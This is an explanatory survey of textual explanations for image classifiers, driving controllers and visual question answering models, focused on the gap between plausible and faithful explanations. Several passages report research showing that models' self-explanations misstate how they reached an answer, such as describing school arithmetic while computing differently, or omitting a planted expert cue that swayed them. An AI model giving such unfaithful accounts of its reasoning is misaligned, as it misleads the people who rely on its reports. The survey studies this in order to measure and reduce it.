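# Textual Explanations for Vision Models: Captioning, Visual Question Answering and Visual Dialogue

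## What does it mean for a sentence to explain a vision model?

A vision model is a program that computes something from an image, such as a label, a description or the answer to a question. Modern vision models are neural networks with millions or billions of numerical weights set by training, and nobody can tell why a model produced a particular output by reading those weights. A textual explanation, which papers often call a natural language explanation, is a free-form sentence offered as the reason for an output. Much of its appeal is that people without technical training can read it. But the sentence can sound right and still be wrong about the model, and readers usually have no way to tell.

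### The models and their tasks

An image classifier takes an image and outputs one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on images that people have labelled. For instance, *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species.

An image captioning system produces a sentence that describes an image. It learns from images paired with captions that people wrote. For the widely used *Microsoft COCO Captions* collection, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) gathered five captions per image from crowd workers. They told the workers to describe the important parts of the scene and to leave out what might have happened before or afterwards. Such captions describe the scene and give hardly any reasons.

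In visual question answering (VQA), a model takes an image and a question in ordinary language and produces an answer in words. It is trained on images with questions and human answers. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) released a dataset in *VQA* with about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. About 89% of those answers are a single word, so a VQA answer alone doesn't show what it is based on.

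Visual dialogue extends this to a series of connected questions about one image. The system receives the image, the earlier questions and answers, and a new question, and outputs the next answer. It needs the earlier questions and answers because a question like "Which one is holding a racket?" makes sense only in context. To get training data, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, paired crowd workers in a live chat. One worker saw the picture, while the other saw only a caption and asked ten questions to imagine the scene.

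A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, and a single VLM can do all the language tasks above. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a visual encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model that generates text, and a connector that links the two. Training commonly has two stages, as described in *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026). First, the connector learns from many image-caption pairs while the encoder and the language model stay fixed. Then the connector and the language model learn together from images paired with instructions and the desired responses.

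### One sentence, three claims

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bird "cardinal", and the text beside the label reads "because it has a red crest". This text could be a claim about the photograph, that the bird in it has a red crest. It could also be a claim about cardinals, that red crests are typical of them and help to tell them from other birds. Or it could be a claim about the classifier, that the red crest helped cause this output.

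Any of these can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a branch hides the bird's head and the classifier based the label on the red body. The text is still correct about the species, but the photograph shows no crest, and none influenced the output. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for textual explanations in VQA and similar tasks, has a comparable example. The statement that a person is riding a surfboard on a wave is normally a good reason for the answer "surfing", but it is false when the photograph shows a dog on the board.

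The text could instead read "because it is sitting on a snowy branch". The image does contain snow, but snow does not make a bird a cardinal. If the label stays the same after someone paints out the snow, the snow did not cause the label either.

A text can also misdescribe the image but come close to identifying what caused the prediction. If most cardinals in the training photographs sat at garden feeders, a feeder may now push the classifier towards "cardinal", and a lantern in this photograph may have the same effect. The explanation "because there is a feeder behind the bird" would then be false of the picture and irrelevant to what a cardinal is, but close to the truth about the classifier. A developer would learn more from it than from any remark about the bird's crest.

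An explanation causes the most trouble when it is true of the picture and typical of the class but doesn't name a cause of the model's output. For example, a sentence may cite the cardinal's crest, which is visible in the photograph and described in field guides, even though the classifier would have output "cardinal" without it because of the feeder. A reader can't detect this from the photograph or the sentence, but a counterfactual edit might reveal it. This is a small change to the image, such as recolouring the crest, to see whether the output and the explanation change as they should.

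Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, set up a gap of this kind on purpose. They gave VQA systems greyscale copies of images while the people judging the systems saw the colour originals. One system, given a question about the season, answered "fall" and added "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". Its input contained no green, so green in the picture cannot have led to the answer. (The explanations raised people's ratings of the systems' competence all the same.)

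In VQA, a model's answer may not depend on the image at all. Das and colleagues point out that in the early VQA dataset, answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87% without the image. A model that answers this way relies on a language prior, which is an expectation learned from text, and it can still generate a fluent sentence about what the picture shows.

### Justifying an output and reporting a process

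Researchers noticed early on that "because" can introduce two kinds of explanation. Hendricks and colleagues, who built one of the first captioning systems to explain a classifier, distinguished justification from introspection. A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the output, for example, that a bird is a western grebe because it has red eyes. An introspective explanation describes how the model reached its output, for example, that the bird is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) makes the same distinction using a skier. "He is on a snowy hill wearing skis" is a justification, while a report that the model focused on a certain region when making its decision is introspective.

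Hendricks and colleagues chose to produce justifications because they thought people who know little about computer vision may find them more useful. A good justification, in their view, must be accurate about the particular image, so a definition of the class is not enough. It must also discriminate between classes, which a description of the image may fail to do. For example, "A large bird with a white neck and black back" correctly describes a grebe but would also fit an albatross. These requirements match the claims about the picture and the class in the cardinal example, and neither concerns the cause.

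It is reasonable to build a model that justifies its answers without describing how it reached them. A birdwatcher who recognises a cardinal at a glance can justify the name by pointing to the crest without claiming that this is how she recognised it. But both kinds of explanation use the word "because", so a reader may well mistake a justification for a report of how the model reached its answer. Introspective wording does not show that a sentence is such a report, since a system trained on sentences about where models focus can generate them whether or not they are accurate.

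Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supplied the vocabulary that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They were writing about language-processing systems, but the same definitions apply to vision models. For example, anyone can check the explanation "because it has a red crest" against the photograph and a field guide. Those checks help people judge whether the explanation is plausible, but they can't show whether it is faithful, because that depends on whether the classifier actually used the crest.

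Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. High ratings from human judges are therefore evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Showing that people perform better with the explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do well with this system because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but none of the highlights would have anything to do with how the system reached its output.

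They also argue against a yes-or-no verdict on whether an explanation is faithful. Every explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. The crest sentence might describe the classifier accurately for photographs taken in woodland but wrongly for those taken in gardens.

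### Behaviour and internal computation

An explanation's claim about the cause can be held to a weaker or a stronger standard. The weaker one is behavioural faithfulness, which *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) defines for VLMs as agreement between what a model states about its dependence on its inputs and what it does when those inputs change. In one of the paper's tests, a model receives an image and a text together and states which answer it would have given from either one alone. The researchers then run it on each input separately and compare its answers with those statements. A statement that matches the model's behaviour counts as faithful even if the model's answer is wrong.

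The stronger requirement is that the explanation describe the computation inside the model. Suppose someone recolours the cardinal's crest grey and the label changes to "titmouse". The sentence about the crest has passed a behavioural test, but the label could change this way whether the classifier detects crests or only measures how much red is in the upper part of the image. Adding a red leaf above the grey-crested bird could distinguish these two mechanisms. Each further difference in mechanism requires another edit to detect, and some differences may never affect the output.

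*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that works out the last digit. When a user asks how it got 95, its answer describes the standard school method of carrying the 1. Both methods give 95, and trying other numbers would not reveal the difference between the explanation and the computation as long as the sums were correct. The researchers found it only by tracing the model's internal activity.

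Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, conclude that tests based on inputs and outputs measure self-consistency and should not be called tests of faithfulness. They argue that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model can use different computations to produce an answer and an explanation that agree perfectly. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the older use of "faithfulness" for such tests, arguing that if changing an input changes the output, researchers have learned something real about the model's reasoning, which is that it depends on that input in that context. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Both sides can accept that a behavioural test can refute an explanation, and that passing one shows a dependence but not the mechanism behind it.

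Examining a model's internal activity may not settle the matter either. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, notes that a language model generates an after-the-fact explanation in a separate run of the network, with the answer already given, and nothing guarantees that this run uses whatever determined the answer in the first. The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small language models. In three of the four models tested, the explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The second run may never have used the expert's opinion, or it may have used it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh then looked for the opinion in the models' internal activity. In the most promising case, altering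 the activity along a pattern that encoded the opinion had a clear effect, but a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, which left the question open.

### Where the sentence comes from

How much of the original computation an explanation can reflect depends on what produces it. In one arrangement, a classifier outputs "cardinal", and a second model takes the photograph and the label and generates a reason. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is produced after the output is fixed. Two classifiers might both output "cardinal" for the same photograph, one because of the crest and the other because of the feeder. An explainer that receives only the photograph and the label must treat them identically, so if it names a single cause, it is wrong about at least one of them. Developers can also give the explainer some of the classifier's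 internal features, as Hendricks and colleagues did. This connects the explainer to the classifier's computation, but the explainer still learns to imitate sentences that people wrote, and Jacovi and Goldberg use this design as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness.

A model can also explain itself. NLX-GPT, one of the systems that Sieker and colleagues tested, generates its answer and reason as a single string, "the answer is … because …". A general-purpose VLM can answer first and explain when a user asks. If it writes out its reasoning before the final answer, the answer can depend on that text, which is called a chain of thought. A self-explanation can be faithful because it comes from the same weights as the output, but the arithmetic case shows that it isn't always.

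In the remaining arrangement, an outside model examines the vision model across many images. A VLM might caption several hundred photographs that the classifier labelled "cardinal", find feeders in most of them, and generate the hypothesis that feeders trigger the label. Running the classifier on photographs of sparrows at feeders would then test this hypothesis. The resulting explanation describes the classifier's general behavior and requires no access to its internals.

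### Maps, overlap scores and predictions

Many systems show a saliency map alongside the text or instead of it. This heatmap marks the image regions credited with influencing the output. For the cardinal, it might highlight the bird's head without showing whether the colour or the shape of the crest mattered, a distinction that a sentence can make. The map can also be wrong, so researchers test it by erasing the highlighted regions, which should change the output, or by erasing the rest, which should not.

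The easiest test to run on a generated sentence is a text-overlap score, which compares it with reference sentences that people wrote. BLEU counts how many of the generated sentence's short word sequences also occur in the references and penalises sentences that are too short. METEOR aligns individual words and counts synonyms and words with shared stems as matches. CIDEr gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the dataset, so "red crest" counts for more than "there is a". BERTScore compares words through the vectors a language model assigns to them, so "joyful" can be scored as similar to "happy".

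These scores are weak measures even of plausibility. "Because she has a big smile" and "because her team just scored" can both explain why a girl is happy, but they share almost no words. When *e-ViL* compared ten such measures with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations, the best correlation over all its datasets was 0.293, for BERTScore. Even a perfect match would not show what caused an output, because the people who write reference explanations see only the image and the answer, not how the model works.

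Simulatability comes nearer to the cause. It is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Someone who has read "because it has a red crest" sees a new photograph, of a brown bird at a feeder, and guesses what the classifier will output. If feeders are what counts, the explanation will lead that person astray. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the gain in accuracy that the explanation brings and divide it by the largest gain possible:

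(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who improves from 80% to 85% closes a quarter of the gap to 100% and scores 0.25. With other language models as observers, self-explanations from 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37 on text questions about topics such as heart disease and income. They also helped observers more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a self-explanation contains some information an outsider lacks. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

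## How does a caption explain an image classifier's decision?

An image classifier outputs only a label, so a sentence explaining its decision has to come from an added component. The most direct design attaches a captioning system to the classifier, as Hendricks and colleagues did for bird species in 2016. Their system wrote fluent sentences, but some mentioned features that were missing from the photograph, and the training did not check whether the sentences named what had led to the label. Later work has had more success in keeping captions true to the photograph than in making them name what led to the label.

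### A caption generator that receives the label

The system starts with a classifier that identifies the species correctly in 84% of photographs. The classifier turns each photograph into 8,192 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes the label from them. The sentence generator receives both the features and the predicted label.

The generator consists of two stacked LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The first LSTM receives the previous word. The second receives the first one's output, the image features and the label, and outputs a probability for each possible next word. The system draws a word from these probabilities, feeds it to the first LSTM, and repeats until it draws an end marker.

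The captioning model receives the label as a vector of numbers. The researchers made these vectors by training another LSTM on sentences about the birds and averaging its internal state over the training sentences for each species. The vector for "cardinal" therefore summarizes how people describe cardinals. It is meant to help when the image is ambiguous, for example when a red mark could be an eye or an eyebrow.

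People wrote the training sentences, five per photograph, to describe the birds rather than to explain a classification. Some people who described a bronzed cowbird didn't mention its striking red eyes. A generator that only imitated these sentences would often omit the feature that distinguishes a species, so Hendricks and colleagues added a reward for distinctive sentences.

### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

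Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = L_R − λ · E[R(s)]

L_R is the relevance loss, which is low when the generator assigns high probability to the words people wrote. For a human sentence with words w₁ to w_T it is

L_R = −Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}, image, label)

averaged over the sentences in a training batch. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which a quantity to be minimised needs.)

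In the second term, the discriminative loss, s is a sentence sampled from the generator. The reward R(s) is the probability that a second network assigns to the correct species when it receives only that sentence and not the photograph, so the reward can be high only if the words identify the bird. E is the average over all the sentences the generator might produce, and λ sets how much the reward counts. The researchers trained the second network on human descriptions beforehand and then kept it fixed. It picks the right species for 22% of new human sentences, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species.

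The reward has to apply to whole sentences because "black" and "red eye" each fit many birds, while an all-black bird with a bright red eye is probably a bronzed cowbird. But a reward for whole sentences is hard to train with. Gradient-based training computes how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. A tiny change might raise the probability of "red" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the word drawn is still either "red" or something else, so the reward for a drawn sentence has no useful derivative with respect to the weights. Computing the exact average reward over all possible sentences would avoid this problem, but it is impractical because a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word sentences.

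A policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, borrowed from reinforcement learning, gets around this. The average reward is the sum of p(s)R(s) over all sentences, and only p(s) depends on the generator's weights. Its gradient is therefore the sum of R(s)∇p(s). Because ∇p(s) equals p(s)∇log p(s), this sum is again an average:

∇E[R(s)] = E[R(s) ∇log p(s)]

A few samples are enough to estimate an average. The system samples a sentence, gets its reward from the second network, and changes the weights to make that sentence more probable, in proportion to the reward. A sentence with a reward of 0.6 influences the update twelve times as much as one with a reward of 0.05.

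Neither term of the loss depends on why the classifier chose its label. The generator receives the classifier's features, but it is not trained to single out the ones that led to the label.

### Results on bird photographs

To find out what each part contributed, Hendricks and colleagues compared five versions of the generator:

| Input to the generator | Reward | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank (lower is better) | Expert rank (lower is better) |
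|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | No | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image only | No | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Image and label | No | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image only | Yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Image and label | Yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

CIDEr measures how much a generated sentence overlaps with human descriptions of the same photograph. To find the class rank, the researchers compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species, ranked the species by similarity, and recorded the correct species' position. The full system did best on both measures, and the reward improved CIDEr far more than the label did.

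The expert ranks come from two experienced birdwatchers, who ordered the five sentences for each of 91 photographs by how well they explained the species. Random ordering would give every version a mean rank of 3, so the full system's 2.78 is modestly better than random. The version with the reward but no label came last.

Hendricks and colleagues also asked crowd workers to read a sentence and choose which of two photographs it belonged to. At least four out of five workers chose correctly for 56% of 200 photographs when they read an explanation and for 52% when they read a plain description, a difference of about eight photographs. Both studies measured how well a sentence identifies a bird, not whether it names anything the classifier used.

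### How the label puts absent features into the sentence

The generator given only the label produced one fixed sentence per species, yet these sentences matched the human descriptions of individual photographs slightly better than those of the generator given only the image. Adding the reward to the label-only generator's training raised its CIDEr score to 51.7. Birds of one species look much alike, so a stock description usually fits. A generator can score well by relying on the label, but it then makes mistakes on photographs where the bird differs from the stock description.

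Hendricks and colleagues showed the label's influence by giving the full system photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, each with all three labels in turn. When the label was "painted bunting", the system's explanation included a red belly for every photograph. The image still had some influence. Explanations generated from the label alone included a red spot on the head for every downy woodpecker, while the full system's explanations included it for a bird that had the spot but not for one that lacked it.

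A wrong label affects the explanation in the same way. The classifier mistook one Laysan albatross, a large seabird, for a cactus wren, and the system justified the label by describing a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak. For an albatross that the classifier labelled correctly, the explanation mentioned a white head and a long hooked bill. Explanations of wrong labels often combined features that the photographed bird shared with the predicted species, so they could easily sound reasonable and fail to alert a reader to the mistake.

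### Checking each phrase against the picture

*Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) added a component that checks whether the features mentioned in a sentence are visible in the image. It works on 100 candidate sentences sampled from the 2016 system. Grammatical rules extract phrases such as "red beak" and "black face" from these sentences. For each phrase, an existing grounding model, not trained on the bird photographs, finds the image region that matches best and scores the match.

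These scores are hard to compare. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score much lower than one for "yellow eye" because a belly has less definite edges. The researchers therefore trained another network, the phrase-critic, which takes all the phrases, regions and scores for a sentence and outputs a single score for how well the sentence fits the image.

The phrase-critic learns from pairs of sentences. One is a human description of the photograph. The other is a copy with some attributes changed, so that "red head" might become "black head". The loss for each pair is

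max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

where S_true and S_false are the scores of the two sentences. It falls to zero once the true sentence scores at least one point higher. When explaining a new photograph, the system first discards candidates that are improbable as English and then picks the one with the highest score. Without the first step, a sentence that mentions a long neck twice could win because both mentions match the picture.

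Crowd workers judged phrases for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in about 52% of the sentences that the system picked for fluency alone. With the phrase-critic, this rose to about 60% or 62% (the paper's text and table differ), but more than a third of the chosen sentences still contained at least one error. The share of correct individual phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%. In one case, the system described a bird's black beak as red when the bird was holding a red fruit.

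The phrase-critic makes the sentence a better description of the photograph. But it receives no information about how the classifier computed the label, so it would select the same sentence whichever visible feature had been decisive. Hendricks and colleagues describe the aim as rationalisation, so this limit of the design is not a failure to meet its goal.

### Naming what is missing

People often want to know why a bird is one species and not another, and the 2018 system could include this in its explanations. It explained that one photograph showed a cardinal because the bird was red with a black face, and not a scarlet tanager because it lacked black wings.

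No dataset contained human sentences of this kind, so *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) builds them from ordinary explanations. The method finds a photograph of another species with similar features, such as a scarlet tanager, and collects the phrases that the 2016 system generates for that species. The phrase-critic then picks the phrase that fits the cardinal photograph worst, and a rule turns it into a negative statement. Human descriptions of the photograph mentioned the supposedly missing feature 7.4% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the researchers picked a phrase at random.

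The method doesn't test whether the classifier would output "scarlet tanager" if the wings were black, although a reader could easily take the sentence about the tanager as a prediction that it would. The researchers considered changing the images and observing the output, but found it hard to alter a single feature, such as wing colour, in a natural photograph. They also state that the text "is not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network".

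### Tying the explanation to a controller's attention

Knowing the actual cause of a decision matters more with a self-driving car, because passengers may use the explanation to anticipate what the car will do next. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) tried to connect the explanation to the part of the scene that influenced the driving.

Their controller is a network that takes dashboard-camera images and measurements such as the current speed, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. Its attention mechanism gives each of 240 image regions a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on the weighted sum of the regions' features. After training the controller, the researchers froze it and trained a sentence generator that takes the controller's outputs and visual features as input.

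They linked the two networks in two ways. Under strong alignment, the generator receives the visual features already weighted by the controller's attention. Under weak alignment, the generator computes its own attention weights, and training adds a penalty for departing from the controller's:

penalty = Σ αᵢ log(αᵢ / βᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the controller's weight on region i and βᵢ is the generator's. The penalty is zero when the two maps are identical, and it grows when the generator gives little weight to a region the controller weights heavily. For comparison, a third version had its own attention and no penalty.

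In one clip, the controller's attention fell on the vehicle ahead. The aligned generators produced the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly, whereas the unaligned one produced "because it's turning to the right". Over the whole test set, alignment also raised the overlap with human explanations, from a CIDEr-D score of 62.0 to as much as 69.5 with weak alignment. But when people judged the explanations for 250 clips, they rated 66.0% correct with weak alignment, 64.0% with none and 62.4% with strong alignment, which links the explanation most tightly to the controller. These differences amount to a few clips.

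The sentences for training and testing came from a new dataset, BDD-X, with 77 hours of video in 6,984 clips and more than 26,000 annotated actions. The annotators imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. They had no access to the thoughts of the human drivers or to the workings of the network, which did not yet exist when the videos were made. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these sentences are an observer's rationalisations.

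Strong alignment guarantees that the generator's visual input has passed through the same attention weights as the controller's. This limits how far the sentence can depend on parts of the scene to which the controller gave little weight, but it doesn't determine which feature of an attended region the sentence will mention. If a region contains both a red light and a braking car, the generator may produce "because the light is red" when the controller slowed because of the brake lights. The controller might also have slowed because of its speed reading, which doesn't appear on the attention map. Weak alignment guarantees less, since it only penalises differences between the maps during training.

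An attended region may not affect the driving. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that tested whether attended regions affected the controller's output and removed those that didn't, which shrank the highlighted area by about 60%. They left this filtering for future work, but tried to make the attention maps sparser by penalising spread-out attention. This improved the explanations but made the driving slightly worse. At the penalty strength that gave the best explanations, the average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

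In later datasets, annotators marked more specific evidence. According to the review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), BDD-OIA labels the objects that influence the decision in complicated scenes from BDD-X, and BDD-3AA adds outlines of the objects. These labels make it easier to check whether an explanation mentions the right object, but only by the standard of what people consider relevant.

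Newer driving models built on VLMs can generate a written reason and a planned path in a single run. If the reason comes first, as in a chain of thought, the path can depend on it. This was impossible in the 2018 design because the controller did not receive the text. Researchers could test whether the path depends on the reason by replacing the reason and checking whether the path changes.

### Generating text from a frozen classifier's features

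Since 2023, several methods have dropped the human-written explanations and tried to describe a classifier's own features in words. They leave the classifier's weights unchanged, so they can explain a model already in use.

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) trains a small translator network between a frozen image classifier and a frozen language model. The translator learns from 14 million captioned images to convert the classifier's features into an input from which the language model generates the caption. For a new image, the method samples 1,000 sentences and reports their most frequent words, which reduces the effect of made-up details that appear in only a few sentences. *DeViL* (2023) works similarly but can describe the features at a single location and at several layers of the network.

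TExplain's translator doesn't receive the label, so it can produce words that don't make the prediction look justified. For images of fish, "water" was more prominent than "fish". For an image of a steam locomotive, the words included "smoke" and "track", and the classifier still output the same label after the researchers hid the train. This test supports the explanation better than a human rating could, because it changes the image and observes the output, but it only shows that the background as a whole was enough to produce the label.

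Taghanaki and colleagues also used the words to repair a classifier. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. They took the images whose top word was not "bird", masked the region matching that word, and continued training. Accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup rose from 89.8% to 95.6%, compared with 91.7% for random masking. However, an existing method that masks part of every image and uses no text reached 95.2%, and results varied by several points between runs. Using the words limited masking to about a quarter of the images but did little for accuracy.

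The weakness of this approach is that a translator trained on captions can describe information in the features that the classifier's last layer ignores. The word "water" may correctly describe the features even if water had no effect on the label. The translator may also have learned to add "water" from the captions, since people who mention a fish often mention water too. Taghanaki and colleagues themselves recommend further checks for bias from the language model.

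Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, avoid captions by using the classifier's last layer, which holds one vector of weights for each class. The classifier picks the class whose vector best matches the image's features. The researchers train a small network to turn a text such as "an image of a tench" into the weight vector for that class. Training on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, takes about ten seconds. The network can then convert any other text into the same kind of vector, which the method can compare with the image's features. A frozen language model proposes next words, and the method steers it towards those that make the sentence match the features more closely.

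One classifier labelled a leatherback turtle "volcano", and the generated explanation mentioned lava flows and a bright red glow. For a jellyfish, the explanation mentioned a glow, and most of the jellyfish in the training images were glowing. Both explanations give a developer something to test. But the conversion from text to vectors is rough. When the researchers withheld 100 classes from training and tried to recognise them from their names alone, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got 33% right.

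The measures Sammani and Deligiannis use don't establish their claim that the explanations are faithful, because none of them shows whether the thing an explanation mentions affected the classifier's label. One measure uses CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches an image, to check whether the explanation fits the picture. The method also uses CLIP to choose its final sentence, which gives it an advantage on this measure. The measure closest to the classifier generates an image from the explanation and checks whether that image produces similar features in the classifier. On this measure, the method scored 0.708 for ResNet-50, while systems trained on human explanations scored between 0.703 and 0.710. For some newer classifiers, it did worse than those systems.

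Two papers from 2026 address this directly. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) argue in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* that earlier methods describe what is visible and not what drives the prediction. Their method, TEXTER, isolates the features that matter most to the decision before matching them with text. In a second paper, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) measure a phrase's influence on the class score itself. Their method, FaithTrace, first finds the direction in which the image's features would have to move to match a phrase such as "orange plumage" more closely, using a learned mapping between the classifier's features and CLIP's. It then computes how fast the score would rise along that direction:

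influence = ∇g_c(z) · v

Here z is the image's feature vector, g_c(z) is the score for class c, and v is the direction for the phrase, scaled to length one. A language model writes 100 candidate phrases from the class name alone, and a VLM writes 30 more from the image and the class. The explanation consists of the candidates with the greatest influence.

For ResNet-50, a random phrase from this list pointed in a direction that lowered the class score in 85.5% of cases, even though every phrase was supposed to be relevant to the class. An older method, which picks the phrase most similar to the image, chose one that lowered the score in 39% of cases. This is strong evidence that a phrase can fit an image and still be a poor guide to what the classifier responds to. The figure for FaithTrace was 3.6%, but FaithTrace picks phrases by the same quantity that the test measures, so no other method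 could have done better.

A feature's influence also doesn't show that it caused the decision, because the formula gives the effect of adding more of the feature, whether or not the image contains it. In a ResNet, the last layer is linear, so the gradient of the class score is the same for every photograph. The photograph affects the result only through the direction v and the phrases the VLM contributes. "Red crest" could therefore score highly for a cardinal whose head is behind a branch, which is the same problem the label caused in 2016.

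FaithTrace is probably most useful for identifying possible causes of a classifier's decision. When a classifier labelled a jay "little blue heron", older methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", while FaithTrace picked "wetland habitat". Most of the herons in the training images do stand in wetlands, so the background may have led to the error. Yamauchi and colleagues tested the phrase by moving the classifier's features, but that test depends on CLIP and the learned mapping. Replacing the background behind the jay and running the classifier again would test the phrase without relying on either.

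## How does a visual question answering model explain its own answer?

A VQA model already produces words, so having it also explain its answer seems natural. Early systems used separate networks for the answer and the explanation. Later designs connected the two more closely, until a single model generated both in one string. A closer connection lets the explanation draw on more of what led to the answer, but the usual training doesn't require it to.

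### From two networks to one

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes PJ-X, short for "pointing and justification", a model that answers first and explains afterwards. Its answering network divides the image into a 14-by-14 grid, weights each cell according to the question, and chooses among 3,000 common answers. A second network receives the image, the question, the answer and some of the answering network's intermediate features. It computes new weights over the grid, which users see as a heatmap pointing to the evidence, and an LSTM writes the explanation from the weighted features. Given a picture of a hot dog and the question "Is this a healthy meal?", PJ-X answered "no", mentioned the hot dog and its toppings in its explanation, and highlighted the hot dog in the image.

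The heatmap shows a different set of attention weights from the one the answering network used. Park and colleagues compared both sets with regions that people had marked as evidence. For VQA, the rank correlation was 0.34 for the heatmap and 0.22 for the answering network's own weights. For recognising activities in photographs, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.01. Park and colleagues count the heatmap's higher correlations as better localisation, which is right if the standard is what people consider evidence. But the gap also means that users see a map quite different from the one that fed into the answer.

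The explanations helped people guess whether PJ-X had recognised an activity correctly. People who saw the correct activity but not the system's output guessed right 80.5% of the time with explanations and 51.5% without. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the explaining network receives the system's output and can reveal it. If the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner but the correct activity is not vacuuming, the reader can infer that the system wrongly output "vacuuming".

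In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) objected that PJ-X's justifications don't follow the system's actual processing. Their system segments up to 80 objects in the image, and the answering network gives each one a weight. The explainer receives the weighted object features, combined with the question and the answer. When the explainer generates a noun based on the image, the system links the word to an object and shows both in the same colour.

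Wu and Mooney also selected which human explanations to train on. They used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates each object's contribution to an output from gradients, once for the answer and once for the human explanation. The similarity of the two results is their faithfulness score:

S = cos(contributions to the answer, contributions to the explanation)

If the answering network relied on a surfer but the human explanation was mainly about the waves, S was low and training skipped that explanation. About 30% of the human explanations did not trace back to the objects that mattered for the answer, either because people had given a different reason or because the explainer had failed to connect their words to the right objects. For the remaining explanations, an extra loss term pushed S higher.

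Filtering raised the average S from 0.38 to 0.45, and the extra term raised it to 0.56. Training optimises S directly, so a separate test with LIME is more informative. LIME hides random sets of objects and fits a simple model to the changes in the answer. The match between the two objects LIME ranked as most influential and the objects linked to the explanation rose from 0.601 to 0.705. This supports the claim that the text refers to objects that affected the answer. However, the score measures only how well the linked objects cover the influential ones, so linking extra objects with no influence can't lower it. It also can't show which property of an object mattered. For example, an explanation might mention a surfer's posture when the network relied on his wetsuit.

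e-UG, which the *e-ViL* researchers introduced along with their benchmark, passes on more of the answering network's work. The answering network, UNITER, is a transformer that turns each image region and each question word into a vector that takes all the others into account. UNITER predicts the answer from this joint representation. The language model GPT-2 then receives the vectors, followed by the question and the predicted answer as plain text, and generates the reason. GPT-2 therefore has access to much of what the answer was based on. But it can also ignore the vectors and rely on the question and answer, since it has learned from large amounts of web text what usually goes with such words.

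*NLX-GPT* (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022) removed the separate answering network. A frozen image encoder feeds a small language model, which generates the answer and the reason as one string, such as "coffee because it is a dark liquid with a dark brown top". Training raises the probability of each word in the answer and the reason, given the image, the question and all earlier words. Sammani and colleagues argue that this makes the explanation "internally affiliated and connected to the reasoning process" behind the answer.

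### Does one model mean one cause?

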